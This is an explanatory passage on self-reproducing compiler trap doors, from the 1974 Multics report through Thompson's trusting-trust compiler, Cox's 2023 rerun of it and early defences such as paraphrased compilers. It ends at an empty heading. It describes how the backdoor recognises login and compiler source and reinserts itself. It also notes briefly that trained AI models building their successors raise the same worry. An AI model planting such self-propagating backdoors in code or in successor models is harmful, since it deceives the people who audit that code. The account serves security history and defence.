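# Self-reproducing compiler trap doors, from the 1974 Multics report to diverse double-compiling

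## How a compiler builds itself

A compiler is a program that turns the text programmers write, called source code, into instructions a computer can run. A self-reproducing compiler trap door is a hidden function that is absent from the compiler's source code but returns each time someone rebuilds the compiler from that code. It can also plant hidden functions in other programs, such as the one that checks passwords at login. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the first public description to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who examined the Multics operating system for the US Air Force in 1974. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a working version and made it famous in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", which is why most programmers know it as the trusting-trust attack. Wheeler's dissertation describes a test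 for it. The same worry now extends to trained AI models, which help build their successors and have no source code that a person could read in the ordinary way.

### Source code and binaries

Source code is the text of a program as people write and read it. A processor cannot execute that text, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of numbers that encode elementary steps for the processor, such as adding two values or jumping to another instruction. A binary is also called "object code" or an "executable".

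Here is a complete function in the programming language C:

```
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
```

For an ordinary PC processor, a compiler can reduce this to four bytes, `8d 04 37 c3` in hexadecimal. The first three add the two numbers, and the fourth returns to the code that called the function. The instructions don't contain the names `add`, `a` and `b`, and they wouldn't contain any comment explaining the function either.

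An expert can check four bytes by hand, but a production compiler has millions. Wheeler (2010) says in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that comparing such a binary with its source by hand is impractical, because compilers are large, complex and frequently changed. Optimisation makes the comparison harder, since compilers reorder, merge and delete steps to produce faster programs, and a line of source may have no bytes of its own. A tool that automated the comparison would be about as complex as a compiler and would itself need checking.

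People read source code and run the binaries that a compiler produces from it. Security reviewers also mostly read source, so a reviewer who approves a login program's source may not have examined the binary that the machine runs.

A translation is faithful if the binary corresponds to its source. Wheeler defines this to mean that the binary always behaves as the source specifies, provided the machine it runs on works correctly. A binary that departs from its source on even one input out of billions does not correspond to it. Different binaries can correspond to the same source, and two good C compilers will almost certainly produce different ones from the same program. Correspondence also doesn't make a program safe, since a binary can correspond perfectly to source code that steals passwords.

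### Compilers written in their own language

A compiler is a program with source code, so some compiler has to translate it, very often an older version of the same compiler. GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is written mainly in C and C++, two of the languages it compiles. The Go compiler is written in Go.

Compiling a compiler with itself has practical benefits. A new version often has better optimisations, and Wheeler points out that compiling it with itself applies them to the compiler too. The GCC installation guide recommends the practice for this reason and because it tests the compiler more thoroughly. A compiler is a large and demanding program, so compiling itself is a good first test. Go's developers also wanted to use one language instead of two, and they planned to remove every C program from the Go source tree for version 1.5.

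A compiler cannot build its own first version. Its developers can write that version in another language that already has a compiler, or they can use an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly without first translating the whole of it. Tim Hart and Mike Levin used an interpreter at MIT in 1962. They wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, ran it inside an existing Lisp interpreter, and gave it its own source code as input. The result was a machine-language compiler that no longer needed the interpreter. Programmers call this bootstrapping, which means building a compiler, or a whole system, from an earlier binary, in this case the Lisp interpreter.

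Up to version 1.4, in 2014, the Go toolchain (the compiler and the programs that work alongside it) was written in C. *Go under the hood*, from golang.design, notes that a computer's existing C compiler could build it, with no earlier Go required. Version 1.5 lengthened the compiler's ancestry because, in the words of Go's plan, "you need a working Go toolchain in order to build a Go toolchain".

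The planners meant to keep version 1.4 as the starting point for as long as possible, and it lasted through version 1.19. After that the requirement began to climb. Go's installation page, which a listing on Ecosyste.ms quotes, asks for Go 1.17 to build versions 1.20 and 1.21, Go 1.20 to build 1.22 and 1.23, and Go 1.22 to build 1.24 and 1.25. Somebody who wants Go 1.25 and has only a C compiler can therefore follow this chain:

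C compiler → Go 1.4 → Go 1.17 → Go 1.20 → Go 1.22 → Go 1.25

At each arrow, the binary on the left compiles the source code of the version on the right. Most people shorten the chain by downloading a recent Go binary. The C compiler at the far left also has ancestors, and if it is GCC, they include earlier copies of GCC. The ready-made binaries that a chain like this starts from are called its bootstrap seed.

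The source code and the older binary that compiles it together determine the bytes of a new compiler binary. Anyone can read the source of Go 1.25, but they can't learn from it which binary compiled it or whether that binary was sound.

### The self-rebuild test

The notation c(s) means the output of running compiler binary c on source code s. If s is the source of a login program, c(s) is a login binary, and if s is the source of a compiler, c(s) is a compiler that can process other source code.

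In this notation, c and s alone determine the output. Real compilers have other inputs, and Wheeler lists run-time libraries, random numbers and the order in which parallel threads run. We assume that the person doing the build holds all of these fixed, so the same compiler and source always give the same bytes.

Let s be the clean source code of a compiler, and let b be an older compiler binary without a trap door, perhaps from a different supplier.

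1. Run b on s, and call the result A, so that A = b(s). A behaves as s specifies. Its bytes, however, depend on b, because b's way of translating determined which instructions went into it.
2. Run A on s, and call the result H, so that H = A(s). This time the way of translating is the one that s itself describes.
3. Run H on s. H and A both behave as s specifies, so from the same input they must produce the same output. A(s) was H. Therefore H(s) = H.

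A and H may have hardly a byte in common, since different compilers produced them. But once an honest compiler has translated its own source to produce H, every later rebuild produces an exact copy of H.

GCC's standard build relies on this. Its *Makefile Targets* documentation describes three stages. The compiler already on the machine, which developers call stage 0, builds stage 1. Stage 1 builds stage 2, and stage 2 builds stage 3. In the notation above, stages 0 to 3 are b, A, H, and H(s). The last two should be identical, and the build can compare them. According to the GCC installation guide, a mismatch normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is a potentially serious bug.

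Wheeler calls this comparison the compiler bootstrap test and reports that Wolfgang Goerigk, who stated it as a theorem, credited the idea to Niklaus Wirth's 1986 book *Compilerbau*. According to the theorem, the last two stages agree if the starting compiler is correct, the source is correct and deterministic, every compilation finishes and the hardware works. Agreement does not establish that any of those conditions held.

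Comparing stages 2 and 3 can fail to reveal even an innocent mistake in s, because the comparison tests only the language features that s uses. Suppose a mistake in s makes the compiler translate every division into a multiplication, but s itself never divides anything. The mistake doesn't affect the translation of s, so stages 2 and 3 match bit for bit, even though the compiler mistranslates every program that divides.

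### Where a trap door can sit

"Trap door" is the 1970s term for what programmers now call a backdoor, a hidden function that gives its author access or control. For example, a login program might accept each user's correct password, but also one secret string that works for any account. The secret string is the trigger, the input or condition that activates the trap door. Wheeler calls the code that then does the damage the payload. A Trojan horse is a program that appears to do something useful while helping an outsider get in. The login program as a whole is a Trojan horse, and the extra check inside it is the trap door.

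Ordinary testing will hardly ever find the trap door, because the attacker picks a secret string as the trigger and the program behaves correctly until someone types it. If the string is ten random lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities. A tester who tried a thousand every second would need nearly 4,500 years to try them all.

In the first case, the attacker writes the extra check into the login program's source code. The attacker may disguise it, but people read that code, so a careful reviewer has a chance of finding it.

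The attacker may instead alter the login binary and leave the source alone, so a reviewer who reads the source finds nothing. But anyone who recompiles the source gets a clean login program and can expose the change by comparing the new binary with the old one, provided the compiler and its settings are the same. Wheeler writes that some developers trust this check and conclude that the source represents the product if recompiling it gives the same binary.

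That faith is misplaced if the attacker has altered the compiler. Let Y be a compiler binary that works properly except when its input is the login program, in which case it adds the secret check to the output. The login source is clean, but the binary Y compiles from it contains the trap door. Recompiling the source with Y puts the trap door back, so comparing the new binary with the old one shows no difference. Compiling the login program triggers the trap door in Y, and typing the secret string later triggers the one in the login binary.

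The obvious remedy is to rebuild the compiler from its own clean source s, and this works against Y. Y miscompiles only the login program, so it compiles s correctly and Y(s) = H. The output differs from Y, which reveals the intrusion, and installing it replaces Y with a clean compiler.

### Two binaries that pass the same test

Finally, suppose a compiler binary X treats the login program as Y does and differs from an honest compiler on one other input. When X compiles s, the clean compiler source, it outputs X instead of H.

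| Input | Output of H | Output of Y | Output of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program | Faithful binary | Faithful binary | Faithful binary |
| The login program | Faithful binary | Binary with a trap door | Binary with a trap door |
| s, the clean compiler source | H | H | X |
| Does the rebuilt compiler match the original? | Yes | No | Yes |

Wheeler says that an attack worth making needs at least two triggers in the compiler, one that does something useful for the attacker and one that carries the attack into the next compiler. Y has only the first. An X must be able to reproduce itself, and Thompson showed that this is possible by building one.

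Suppose someone has a compiler binary c and its source code s. She has read every line of s and correctly concluded that it is clean. She runs c on s and gets c back, bit for bit. She would get this result whether c is H or X, since H(s) = H and X(s) = X. Her test shows only that c is one of at least two solutions to the equation c(s) = c. Wheeler writes that checking whether a compiler can regenerate itself "does not prove the absence of malice".

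A three-stage build that starts from X does no better. Stage 1 is X(s), which is X. Stages 2 and 3 are also X, so the final comparison succeeds. If she had started from the honest compiler b, the same commands on the same source would have produced H. The result depends on the starting binary, which nobody reads.

The compiler she has is either H, which corresponds to s, or X, which does not. She cannot find out which by reading s further, because s is clean in both cases, or by rebuilding with c. She needs evidence of correspondence that does not depend on trusting the suspect compiler.

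## Ken Thompson's working version and the 1984 lecture

Karger and Schell described the compiler trap door in their June 1974 report on the Multics operating system. Within about a year, Ken Thompson had built one at Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory where he and Dennis Ritchie created Unix. He explained it publicly in October 1983, in his Turing Award lecture. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the three-page version printed in *Communications of the ACM* in August 1984, explains the idea in three stages but only sketches the code. The code was published forty years after the lecture. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go language, asked Thompson for it, ran it, and annotated it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) on his blog, research!rsc.

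Thompson's acknowledgment credits the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics. His reference list gives it as "Unknown Air Force Document", and he asked anyone who knew the proper reference to send it to him. 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022) identifies the document as Karger and Schell, *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, ESD-TR-74-193, volume II, pages 51 and 52. It is unclear when Thompson learned this, and 3OHA doesn't know whether anyone ever told him. But Leichter, who had known Karger in the 1970s, writes in *Credit for Trusting Trust* (2013) that Thompson cites both men by name. The 1984 printing doesn't name them, so this points to a later, corrected version.

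### A program that prints itself

Thompson's first stage is a puzzle from his college days, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Simply putting the source code in a print command fails, because the text to be printed would have to include both the command and itself.

The way out is to use one piece of text twice. Hearn (1989), in *Portable Self-Replicating C Contest*, put the trick into English: an instruction to write out a quotation and then write it again in quotation marks, where the quotation is the instruction itself. Here is the same trick in the programming language Python:

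```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. That text is nearly the whole program, with the marker `%r` standing where the text itself should go. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of `s` and prints the result. Python works through the stored text from left to right:

1. It copies `s = ` as it stands.
2. At `%r` it inserts `s` in quotation marks, which completes the first line of the program.
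3. At `\n` it starts a new line.
4. It copies `print(s %% s)`, turning the doubled percent sign into a single one, which gives the second line.

The output is the same two lines. Programmers now call such a program a quine.

Thompson's own example, in C, stores its text as a long list of character codes. It prints the list as numbers and then prints the same list as text. He points out that another program can easily write this one, and that this one can carry any amount of "excess baggage", which it reproduces along with the rest. He needs both properties later. The baggage can be a comment or working code. In the Python version, for example, anyone can add a comment at the end of the second line and again at the end of the stored text, and the program will print itself with the comment included.

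### A value that only the binary holds

The second stage involves nothing malicious. C programmers write `\n` in text to mean a new line, which the machine stores as the number 10, so the compiler has to replace `\n` with 10. Its source code can do this with a line that amounts to "if the character after the backslash is n, return `'\n'`". That line doesn't contain the number 10, but it works because the older binary that compiles it already turns `'\n'` into 10, and so puts a 10 into the new binary.

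Cox explains that the first version of the line must contain the number 10, because no existing compiler would accept `'\n'`. The programmer compiles that version, installs the result, and then replaces the 10 in the source with `'\n'`. After that, each new compiler binary gets the number from the binary that compiled it.

In the lecture, the compiler already handles `\n`, and Thompson adds `\v`, the vertical tab, whose code is 11. Let b be the old compiler binary, s₁ the source that contains the number 11, and s₂ the source that contains `'\v'` in its place.

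- b(s₂) fails with an error message, because b has no rule for `\v`.
- b(s₁) succeeds and gives a new binary, c₁, which turns `\v` into 11.
- c₁(s₂) now succeeds, and its result also turns `\v` into 11.

The programmer can delete s₁ and keep only s₂. Thompson calls this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, the compiler would have passed it on in the same way, and a reader of s₂ could not have noticed.

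### Two Trojan horses

The third stage combines the first two. Thompson adds a test to the part of the compiler that handles each line of source. If the line matches a chosen pattern, the compiler compiles different code instead. His first pattern matches code in the Unix `login` command, and the replacement makes `login` accept either the user's real password or one that Thompson knows.

Anyone who glanced through the compiler's source would see that test, so Thompson adds a second one, which matches the compiler's own source. When it finds a match, the compiler substitutes a self-reproducing program that inserts both tests. He compiles this modified source with the normal compiler, installs the resulting binary as the official one, and restores the clean source. Whenever that binary compiles the clean source, it inserts both tests into the new binary.

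The third stage needs a quine because the clean compiler source does not mention the trap door at all, so the binary has to supply the whole text of the addition, including the code that reproduces that text. In the second stage's `\v` example, the final source still mentions `'\v'`, so the binary has to supply only a number.

### The program in nih.a

In March 2023 Thompson told an audience at a Linux conference that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox saw the recording in September and asked for the code, and Thompson sent him an archive called `nih.a`, short for "not invented here". It holds a 99-line C program and a 20-line script that prepares the program for use. Both fit the C compiler of Sixth Edition Unix, the 1975 release known as V6.

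Thompson's program edits the source text as the compiler reads it. Cox had expected it to search some complicated internal representation of the code. The first part of the compiler, the preprocessor, reads the source one line at a time. In the infected compiler, it calls `codenih` after reading each line. This function compares the line with a few fixed strings and, if it finds a match, adds some text to the end of the line. The later parts of the compiler translate the altered text, while the source file on disk stays the same.

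For `login`, the string is `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the statement that encrypts the typed password for comparison with the stored one. `codenih` adds a check for the password "codenih", while ordinary passwords still work. If the user typed "codenih", the added code skips to the end of both strings being compared, so they match and `login` lets the user in.

Recognising the compiler takes more care, because some of its lines could easily occur in other programs. `codenih` keeps a counter, which starts at zero:

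| Counter | Line in the compiler's source | Text that `codenih` adds | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `av[4] = "-P";` | None | 1 |
| 1 | `while(getline()) {` | A call to `codenih` | 2 |
| 2 | `fflush(obuf);` | A call to `repronih` | 3 |

The first of these lines is distinctive. The second is the loop that reads the source, which is too common to identify the compiler by itself, so `codenih` ignores it until the counter is 1. The third comes where the preprocessor finishes its output. The two added calls hook the trap door into the new compiler, but the functions they call do not exist in the clean source. A second function, `repronih`, supplies them by writing the text of the whole trap door after the last line of the compiler's source, but only if the counter has reached 3.

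The compiler had an option that displayed the preprocessor's output, where a programmer would have seen the added text. To avoid being caught this way, Thompson made `codenih` do nothing when somebody used that option.

### How the stored copy is rewritten

`repronih` has to write out the trap door's source code, which includes a stored copy of itself in an array called `nihstr`. The array stores each character as a base-8 number, such as `0156` for the letter n. It would never end if it also had to hold the text of its own numbers, so it holds a single percent sign in their place, like the `%r` in the Python program.

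`repronih` goes through the array in five phases:

1. It writes everything before the percent sign as ordinary text.
2. It returns to the start and writes the same stretch again as numbers.
3. It carries on in numbers through the percent sign and everything after it.
4. It returns to the start and reads as far as the percent sign without writing anything.
5. It writes everything after the percent sign as ordinary text.

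The result is the opening of the program, followed by the full list of numbers and the rest of the program, exactly as in the source that produced it. The method works only if the percent sign occurs once, so Thompson's code tests for that character by its number, 045.

The script in the archive makes the first copy, so nobody has to type the numbers. It removes the tabs, lists the characters as base-8 numbers and inserts the list at the percent sign. In Cox's run, adding the array increased the text from 1,163 bytes to 7,576.

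### Running it

Cox (2023), in *trusting trust code*, announced the results along with a simulator he had written for V6 programs, which ran on the PDP-11 minicomputer. He copied the clean compiler source, `cc.c`, to `ccevil.c` and added the two calls and the text of the trap door by hand. He then compiled both files with the ordinary compiler, which produced a binary of 10,724 bytes from the clean source and one of 12,918 bytes from the modified source.

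Then he compiled the clean source, which contained no trap door, with each of the two new compilers. The clean compiler produced 10,724 bytes again, and the infected one produced 12,918.

The infected output differed from the compiler that had made it by six bytes. These were part of a file name, because this compiler stores the name of the file it compiles and Cox had called his modified file `ccevil.c`. When he compiled the clean source again with the new binary, the output matched that binary byte for byte. The infected binary is therefore a real example of X in the first section's table, with X(s) = X.

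Cox installed X as the system's compiler and rebuilt the compiler and `login` from their clean sources. He then logged in as root, the account with full control of the machine, by typing "codenih".

He also made a version for the present-day Go compiler, which turns a program that prints "hello, world" into one that prints "backdoored!". He deleted his changes from the source, confirmed that no trace remained there, and rebuilt the compiler, but the rebuilt compiler still altered the program.

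### The release at Bell Labs

The files in the archive have modification times from the early hours of 19 June 1975. Cox infers from the code that the trap door is later than Fifth Edition Unix, released in June 1974. That edition's preprocessor skipped any file that did not begin with `#`, and the compiler's source did not, so the trap door could not have copied itself there. The Air Force report that inspired the trap door also dates from June 1974. Cox thinks Thompson's code most likely dates from early 1975.

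The first public account that names Thompson's experiment seems to be *Joy of reproduction* (Ritchie, 1982), a message sent to an online discussion group in November 1982, almost a year before the lecture. Ritchie described the trap door and said that he and Thompson had installed it on another system at Bell Labs, where it lasted for several months. He added that the idea came from a report on Multics and that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained it. John Mashey, who had worked where the trap door was installed, replied the same day. *Need trojan horse info* (Plotnick, 1983) reposted both messages a month before Thompson spoke.

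Mashey belonged to the group that made the Programmer's Workbench (PWB), a version of Unix for large software projects. The group worked in Piscataway, New Jersey, and fetched new software from Thompson's machine at Murray Hill. Mashey's reply, *Joy of Reproduction* (1982), explains why a compiler was a good place to hide the trap door. Ritchie kept adding features to C and then using them in the compiler's own source, so an old compiler could seldom compile the new one. The PWB group therefore had to take the binary as well as the source, which Mashey says "helped the trap considerably". The group had also been criticising Thompson and Ritchie over security, and the trap door arrived soon afterwards.

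In 2023, Thompson described the release as a controlled test in which he "got somebody to steal it", then watched to see whether they would find the trap door. His colleague McIlroy gives a slightly different account in a 2021 mailing-list thread, *Thompson trojan put into practice*. He remembers that somebody at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it. Both accounts can be true if Thompson left the compiler there to be taken. Some later accounts say the victim was the Unix Support Group, including 3OHA and CNCF's *“Unix Support Group” event*, an entry in a list of software supply-chain attacks that relies on secondary sources. Cox went through many tellings and settled on PWB. Thompson, who made the trap door, and Mashey, who worked where it ran, also say it was PWB.

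### How PWB noticed, and how the infection ended

In the 2021 thread, Thompson says that the compiler was discovered because it grew by a byte when PWB recompiled it, and by another byte the next time. "the extra byte was my bug", he writes. Each rebuild added a zero byte to a stored string, which Cox concludes must have been `nihstr`. Cox also points out that V6 rounded the size of a binary up to an even number, so the file would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild rather than by one byte each time. The surviving code does not have the bug, and Thompson did not keep the version that did, so the program Cox ran differs from the one PWB copied.

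That bug removed the trap door's main protection. A compiler that grows when it compiles its own source does not satisfy c(s) = c, so comparing a few successive rebuilds is enough to show that something is wrong.

Mashey remembers a different clue. Compiler binaries then included a table of function names, and he wrote in 1982 that the giveaway was a name in that table that appeared nowhere in the source. He thought PWB would never have found the trap door if Thompson had not lazily made it a separate function. In the 2021 thread, Linderman recalls that Larry Wehr listed the names in the binary, possibly because of the extra byte, and found the stray one, which could reconcile the two accounts.

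They also disagree about whether PWB understood what it had found. Thompson said in 2021 that he wasn't sure they ever did, and in 2023 he said they had not. Mashey says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018) that after his colleague, probably his officemate, found the odd name, Mashey logged in to Thompson's machine and found the code. This fits his 1982 message, in which he wrote that nobody would have known what had happened if Thompson had not left everything lying around. Mashey's account deserves more weight on this point because he was describing his own actions, while Thompson was judging PWB from outside. His account doesn't settle whether he understood the trap door before or after it had stopped copying itself.

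Thompson and Ritchie give different accounts of how the trap door stopped reproducing. Thompson says that people at PWB played with the compiler until they "broke the quine part". Ritchie says that somebody copied in a preprocessor binary from another system. Either would have left a compiler that no longer reinfected itself. Ritchie's account is decades older, but both men were describing events on somebody else's machine.

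### The rumour that it escaped

Thompson did not say in the lecture whether the infected compiler ever left Bell Labs. LeFebvre, in *Trojan horses*, reread the lecture expecting a statement that it had not, but found none. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, repeats two reports that the altered `login` reached BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, and that somebody used it to log in late one night as "kt".

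Cox calls the story false. Thompson told him that the program could not have reached BBN, and in every account of the PWB episode it went no further than PWB. Cox also cites the code, which accepts "codenih" only as the password of an existing account, so nobody could have used it to log in as "kt" on a machine without a "kt" account.

The argument from the code is narrower than Cox's verdict, since it rules out an invented user name but not a copy on a machine where that account existed. The rest of the case depends on testimony, which has been consistent over four decades. Ritchie promised in 1982 that no distributed Unix had contained the trap door. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025) reproduces a 2011 email in which Thompson tells an inquirer that he built it and did not distribute it. Mashey, who had no part in making it, knew of no other group that found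 it.

Ritchie wrote that the experiment took place around the time the US National Security Agency was first acquiring Unix. In his Computer History Museum interview, Mashey recalls overhearing Thompson and Robert Morris, who sometimes consulted for the agency, wonder whether they could get the trap door into the agency, and Morris remark that its people didn't really have a sense of humor.

The source code did become public, though no one noticed. Ritchie gave a collection of old tapes to the curator of a Unix archive in 1997. The archive published the full set, including `nih.a`, in July 2023, a few months before Cox's article.

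### Trusting people instead of code

Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and he is warier still of software from firms that hire programmers like himself. He adds that no amount of source-level checking will protect anyone. The lecture's subtitle ends, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

Thompson's claim about source code follows from his example, since an infected compiler and an uninfected one can both reproduce themselves from the same clean source. Cox's run proves this for one real compiler, and the small size of the program suggests that other compilers would not be much harder to infect.

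Thompson claims more than that in his first sentence. That claim would follow only if source code were the only evidence about a binary, but PWB found its evidence in the binary itself. Thompson could reply that PWB was lucky, because both clues, the growing string and the stray name, were his mistakes, and a more careful version would have had neither. The episode shows that people can detect a trap door by examining the binary, but not how often they would notice one or how common such trap doors are.

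Taken literally, the moral also sets a standard that nobody meets, because a programmer who wrote every line of her own compiler would still depend on an assembler, a loader (the program that puts a binary into memory) and the microcode inside the processor. Thompson says that he could have chosen any of these instead of the compiler, and that trap doors are harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

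Trusting people has the same problem, because the people who wrote a program may not know what is in its binary. The programmers at PWB were honest and their `login` source was clean, but their compiler still built a `login` that let Thompson in. Anyone who relied on them would have been unknowingly relying on him. Users have to trust everyone who built, stored or copied a binary in the compiler's ancestry, and few users could name those people.

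In the rest of his moral, Thompson criticises newspapers and films for making heroes of young people who break into computers, such as the 414 gang. He argues that breaking into a computer should carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, whether or not the door was locked. This is consistent with his subtitle, because if users cannot check everything they run, much depends on what other people are willing to do to them.

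Thompson does not discuss what would happen if somebody compiled the clean source with a compiler from elsewhere. Yet if Ritchie's memory is right, the infection at PWB ended in a similar way, when a binary with a different history replaced the infected one.

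## What limits the attack, and the countermeasures proposed before 2005

Thompson had helped create the system his trap door infected, yet the trap door lasted only a few months at PWB. To make one last longer, an attacker needs one chance to replace a compiler binary, a way to recognise the target program, and a way to recognise future versions of the compiler. Any of these can fail, and most early countermeasures tried to make one of them fail.

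### What the attacker needs

McDermott (1988), in *A Technique for Removing an Important Class of Trojan Horses*, lists the access that the attack requires. The attacker must read the compiler's source at least once, run the compiler at least once to debug the trap door, and overwrite the compiler's binary once. The attacker can do the reading and debugging on another machine, and needs access to the victim's system only to install the altered binary. If the compiler is open source, anyone can do this preparation.

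That single replacement can compromise every system that developers build with the infected compiler, even if the compiler is not present on those systems. The compiler translates the trap door with its own code generator, so the trap door fits any processor the compiler produces code for.

Wheeler considers access to the binary harder to get than the skill the attack requires. Universities teach compiler construction as a standard subject, and one person can write the small amount of code needed. Some people already have access, and others might get it through a network break-in, bribery or deception.

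Recognition is less dependable because Thompson's program compares lines of source with fixed strings. If a maintainer of `login` renames the variable `pwbuf`, the line `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` no longer matches, and the next `login` binary has no trap door. If somebody rewrites the compiler's line `av[4] = "-P";`, the next compiler binary has no trap door either.

Changing only `fflush(obuf);` would be worse for the attacker. The counter would stop at 2, after the infected compiler had added a call to `codenih` but before it could add the function itself. The build would then fail with an error about a missing function whose name appears nowhere in the source.

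Wheeler calls this weakness "fragility". A trigger may fail to fire or fire on the wrong program, and the payload may stop working when the system changes. An attacker can compensate with many narrow triggers, so that another fires when one fails. Programmers may also mistake a malfunction for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it. But McDermott points out that a more complex trap door takes longer to write and test, is more likely to contain errors, and is probably easier to detect because it is larger. Even a small error can expose the trap door, as the extra byte at PWB did.

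### Why no recogniser is perfect

No program can always recognise a compiler by what it does. If one could, an attacker could use it to identify the compiler however much somebody rewrote the source text.

Suppose R is a program that reads any source code and always answers correctly whether it does the same as the compiler source s on every input. With the trick from Thompson's first stage, a programmer can write a program q that holds a copy of its own source. q runs R on that copy and then does the opposite of what R answers:

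- If R answers yes, q ignores its input and outputs nothing.
- If R answers no, q behaves exactly as s specifies.

R is wrong about q in both cases, so R cannot exist.

Defenders face the same limit. Skrimstad (2018) notes in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds* that the equivalence of source code and compiled code is undecidable, so no tool can determine for every source and every binary whether the two correspond.

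This hinders the attacker less than it might seem to. It guarantees only that every recogniser will miss some disguised compiler or mistake some other program for one. The attacker needs to recognise only the versions that people will write, and a new version usually shares most of its text with the previous one. McDermott accepts that a trap door could even recognise some compilers by their function. For example, many programmers generate parts of a compiler with standard tools, which leave regular patterns in the code.

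### Is the attack undetectable?

In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Schneier (2006) summed up the common view as "everyone knows that there’s no defense", then presented Wheeler's work as an exception. He also wrote that Thompson's victim never noticed the attack, even after disassembling the binaries, because the compiler had rigged the disassembler, the program that turns a binary back into readable instructions. Wheeler gives much the same account in his dissertation.

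The evidence from PWB contradicts the first part, since people there noticed that something was wrong with the compiler. Wheeler has corrected this on his web page, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, though he knows of no evidence that anyone recognised an attack. Mashey's account suggests that people at PWB did. The program that Thompson kept contains nothing that would alter a disassembler.

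The trap door must be somewhere in the binary, even though it is invisible in the clean source. X and H give different outputs for the same input, so their bytes must differ, and any tool that displays the bytes correctly will show the difference.

To hide the difference, the attacker must also corrupt the tools that would reveal it, such as the disassembler, the debugger and the programs that compare files or report their size. The attacker's code must recognise each of these programs, and each one adds a chance of making a mistake. Somebody can still copy the binary to a computer whose software has a different ancestry and examine it there, unless the copying program is corrupted too.

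A trap door that is visible in the binary can still go unnoticed. The infected compiler in Cox's run was about a fifth larger than the clean one, but the same number of extra bytes would be easy to miss in a modern compiler. The victim also has no copy of H to compare against.

A trap door's visible effects can also reveal it. Wheeler repeats a story by Mike Stute, who was trying to modify a program in which hidden messages kept reappearing. After 15 days he realised that the compiler was inserting them. A former graduate student had altered the compiler so that it reinfected itself even when rebuilt from its source, and it also put a backdoor into the login program. The story rests on Stute's word. If it is accurate, the attack was discovered because the messages were visible, and a trap door that only waited for a password would not have given that clue.

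### Inspecting binaries and guarding compilers

The most direct countermeasure is to read the binary. In *Re: LWN - The Trojan Horse* (1998), a message to a mailing list on open-source software, the programmer Henry Spencer said that people had verified binaries by hand for small and especially critical aerospace programs. Like Wheeler, he considered this impractical in general.

Wheeler describes tools that do some of the searching by scanning binaries for stored text that looks like a password, unexpected network connections, or date checks that might belong to a time bomb. An attacker can run the same tools and keep revising the trap door until they no longer detect it.

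Random testing is also unlikely to expose the trap door. In one method that Wheeler reviews, a tool generates random programs, compiles each with two compilers and checks whether the compiled versions behave differently. This finds unintentional bugs, but a random program will almost never be the login program or the compiler's own source, which are what trigger the trap door.

Another approach is to restrict who can change the compiler. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell trace one such rule to the warning about compiler trap doors in their 1974 report. To earn Class A1, the top rating in the US government's criteria for secure computers, a supplier had to build new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict configuration control, which means that the supplier approves and records every change to it. This can keep a trap door out of a clean compiler, but it also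 preserves one that is already there. Spencer thought configuration control helpful but easy to get wrong, and mentioned that viruses had occasionally reached customers inside commercial software.

### Disguising the compiler

Steve Draper turned the attacker's recognition problem into a remedy. His letter, "Trojan horses and trusty hackers", appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 1984, three months after the magazine had printed Thompson's lecture. As Wheeler summarises it, Draper proposed writing a "paraphrase" of the compiler, which does the same job but has a different text, perhaps with a few dummy statements. The defender then compiles twice:

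1. Run the infected compiler X on the paraphrase, s′. If X does not recognise s′, it translates it faithfully, and X(s′) is a clean compiler.
2. Run X(s′) on the ordinary source s. If the paraphrase generates the same code as the original, the result is H.

X has now built its own clean replacement. Draper also suggested that the defender could use a different compiler instead of a paraphrase.

McDermott developed the idea at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and much of his paper is about how hard it is to disguise a compiler well. Scrambling every name in the source might not be enough, because the trap door could look for a pattern in the language's keywords. If the defender scrambled those too, the trap door could look for comments, for a string such as "C Compiler, Version 3.7", or for the only program with 198 error messages. For a stronger disguise, the defender first builds a temporary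 compiler with few features and a lot of unrelated code, then uses it to compile the real one.

He then considers an attacker who responds with a trap door that recognises compilers by their function. To counter this, he recommends writing a very simple compiler by hand and splitting it into many small files that the defender compiles separately, so that no single file contains enough text to identify the program.

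Draper had also foreseen that a trap door could do part of the compiler's real work, so that removing it would leave the system without a working compiler. McDermott gives the example of a trap door in the run-time support, the code that every compiled program needs in order to run. He proposes treating that code the same way as the compiler.

The attacker's most effective response, according to McDermott, is to add a virus to another program. If a defender cleans the compiler, the virus copies the compiler's source, adds the trap door to the copy, compiles it and deletes the evidence. The trap door checks that the virus is still there and restores it if necessary. A good disguise would still work, but the defender would have to keep it in place permanently and extend it to every source file on the system.

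The order of events favours the defender, who can invent a disguise after the attacker has decided what the trap door will recognise, and can keep it secret. However, McDermott does not claim that the technique is certain to work, and says that it makes the outcome depend "more on personal skill and less on system features".

It also requires source code free of trap doors. McDermott disagrees with Thompson about how easily a reader would spot one, and adds that suppliers seldom let customers see a compiler's source.

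Wheeler's main objection is that these methods only move the trust elsewhere. A user who replaces a suspect compiler with the product of a paraphrase or a second compiler must trust that product, and may exchange a clean compiler for an infected one. Every user also has to repeat the work. Wheeler adds that neither author noticed that a successful rebuild should reproduce a clean compiler bit for bit. A defender could therefore have compared H with the suspect binary. A difference would have exposed X, though a match could still have meant that the disguise had failed.

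### Spencer's comparison

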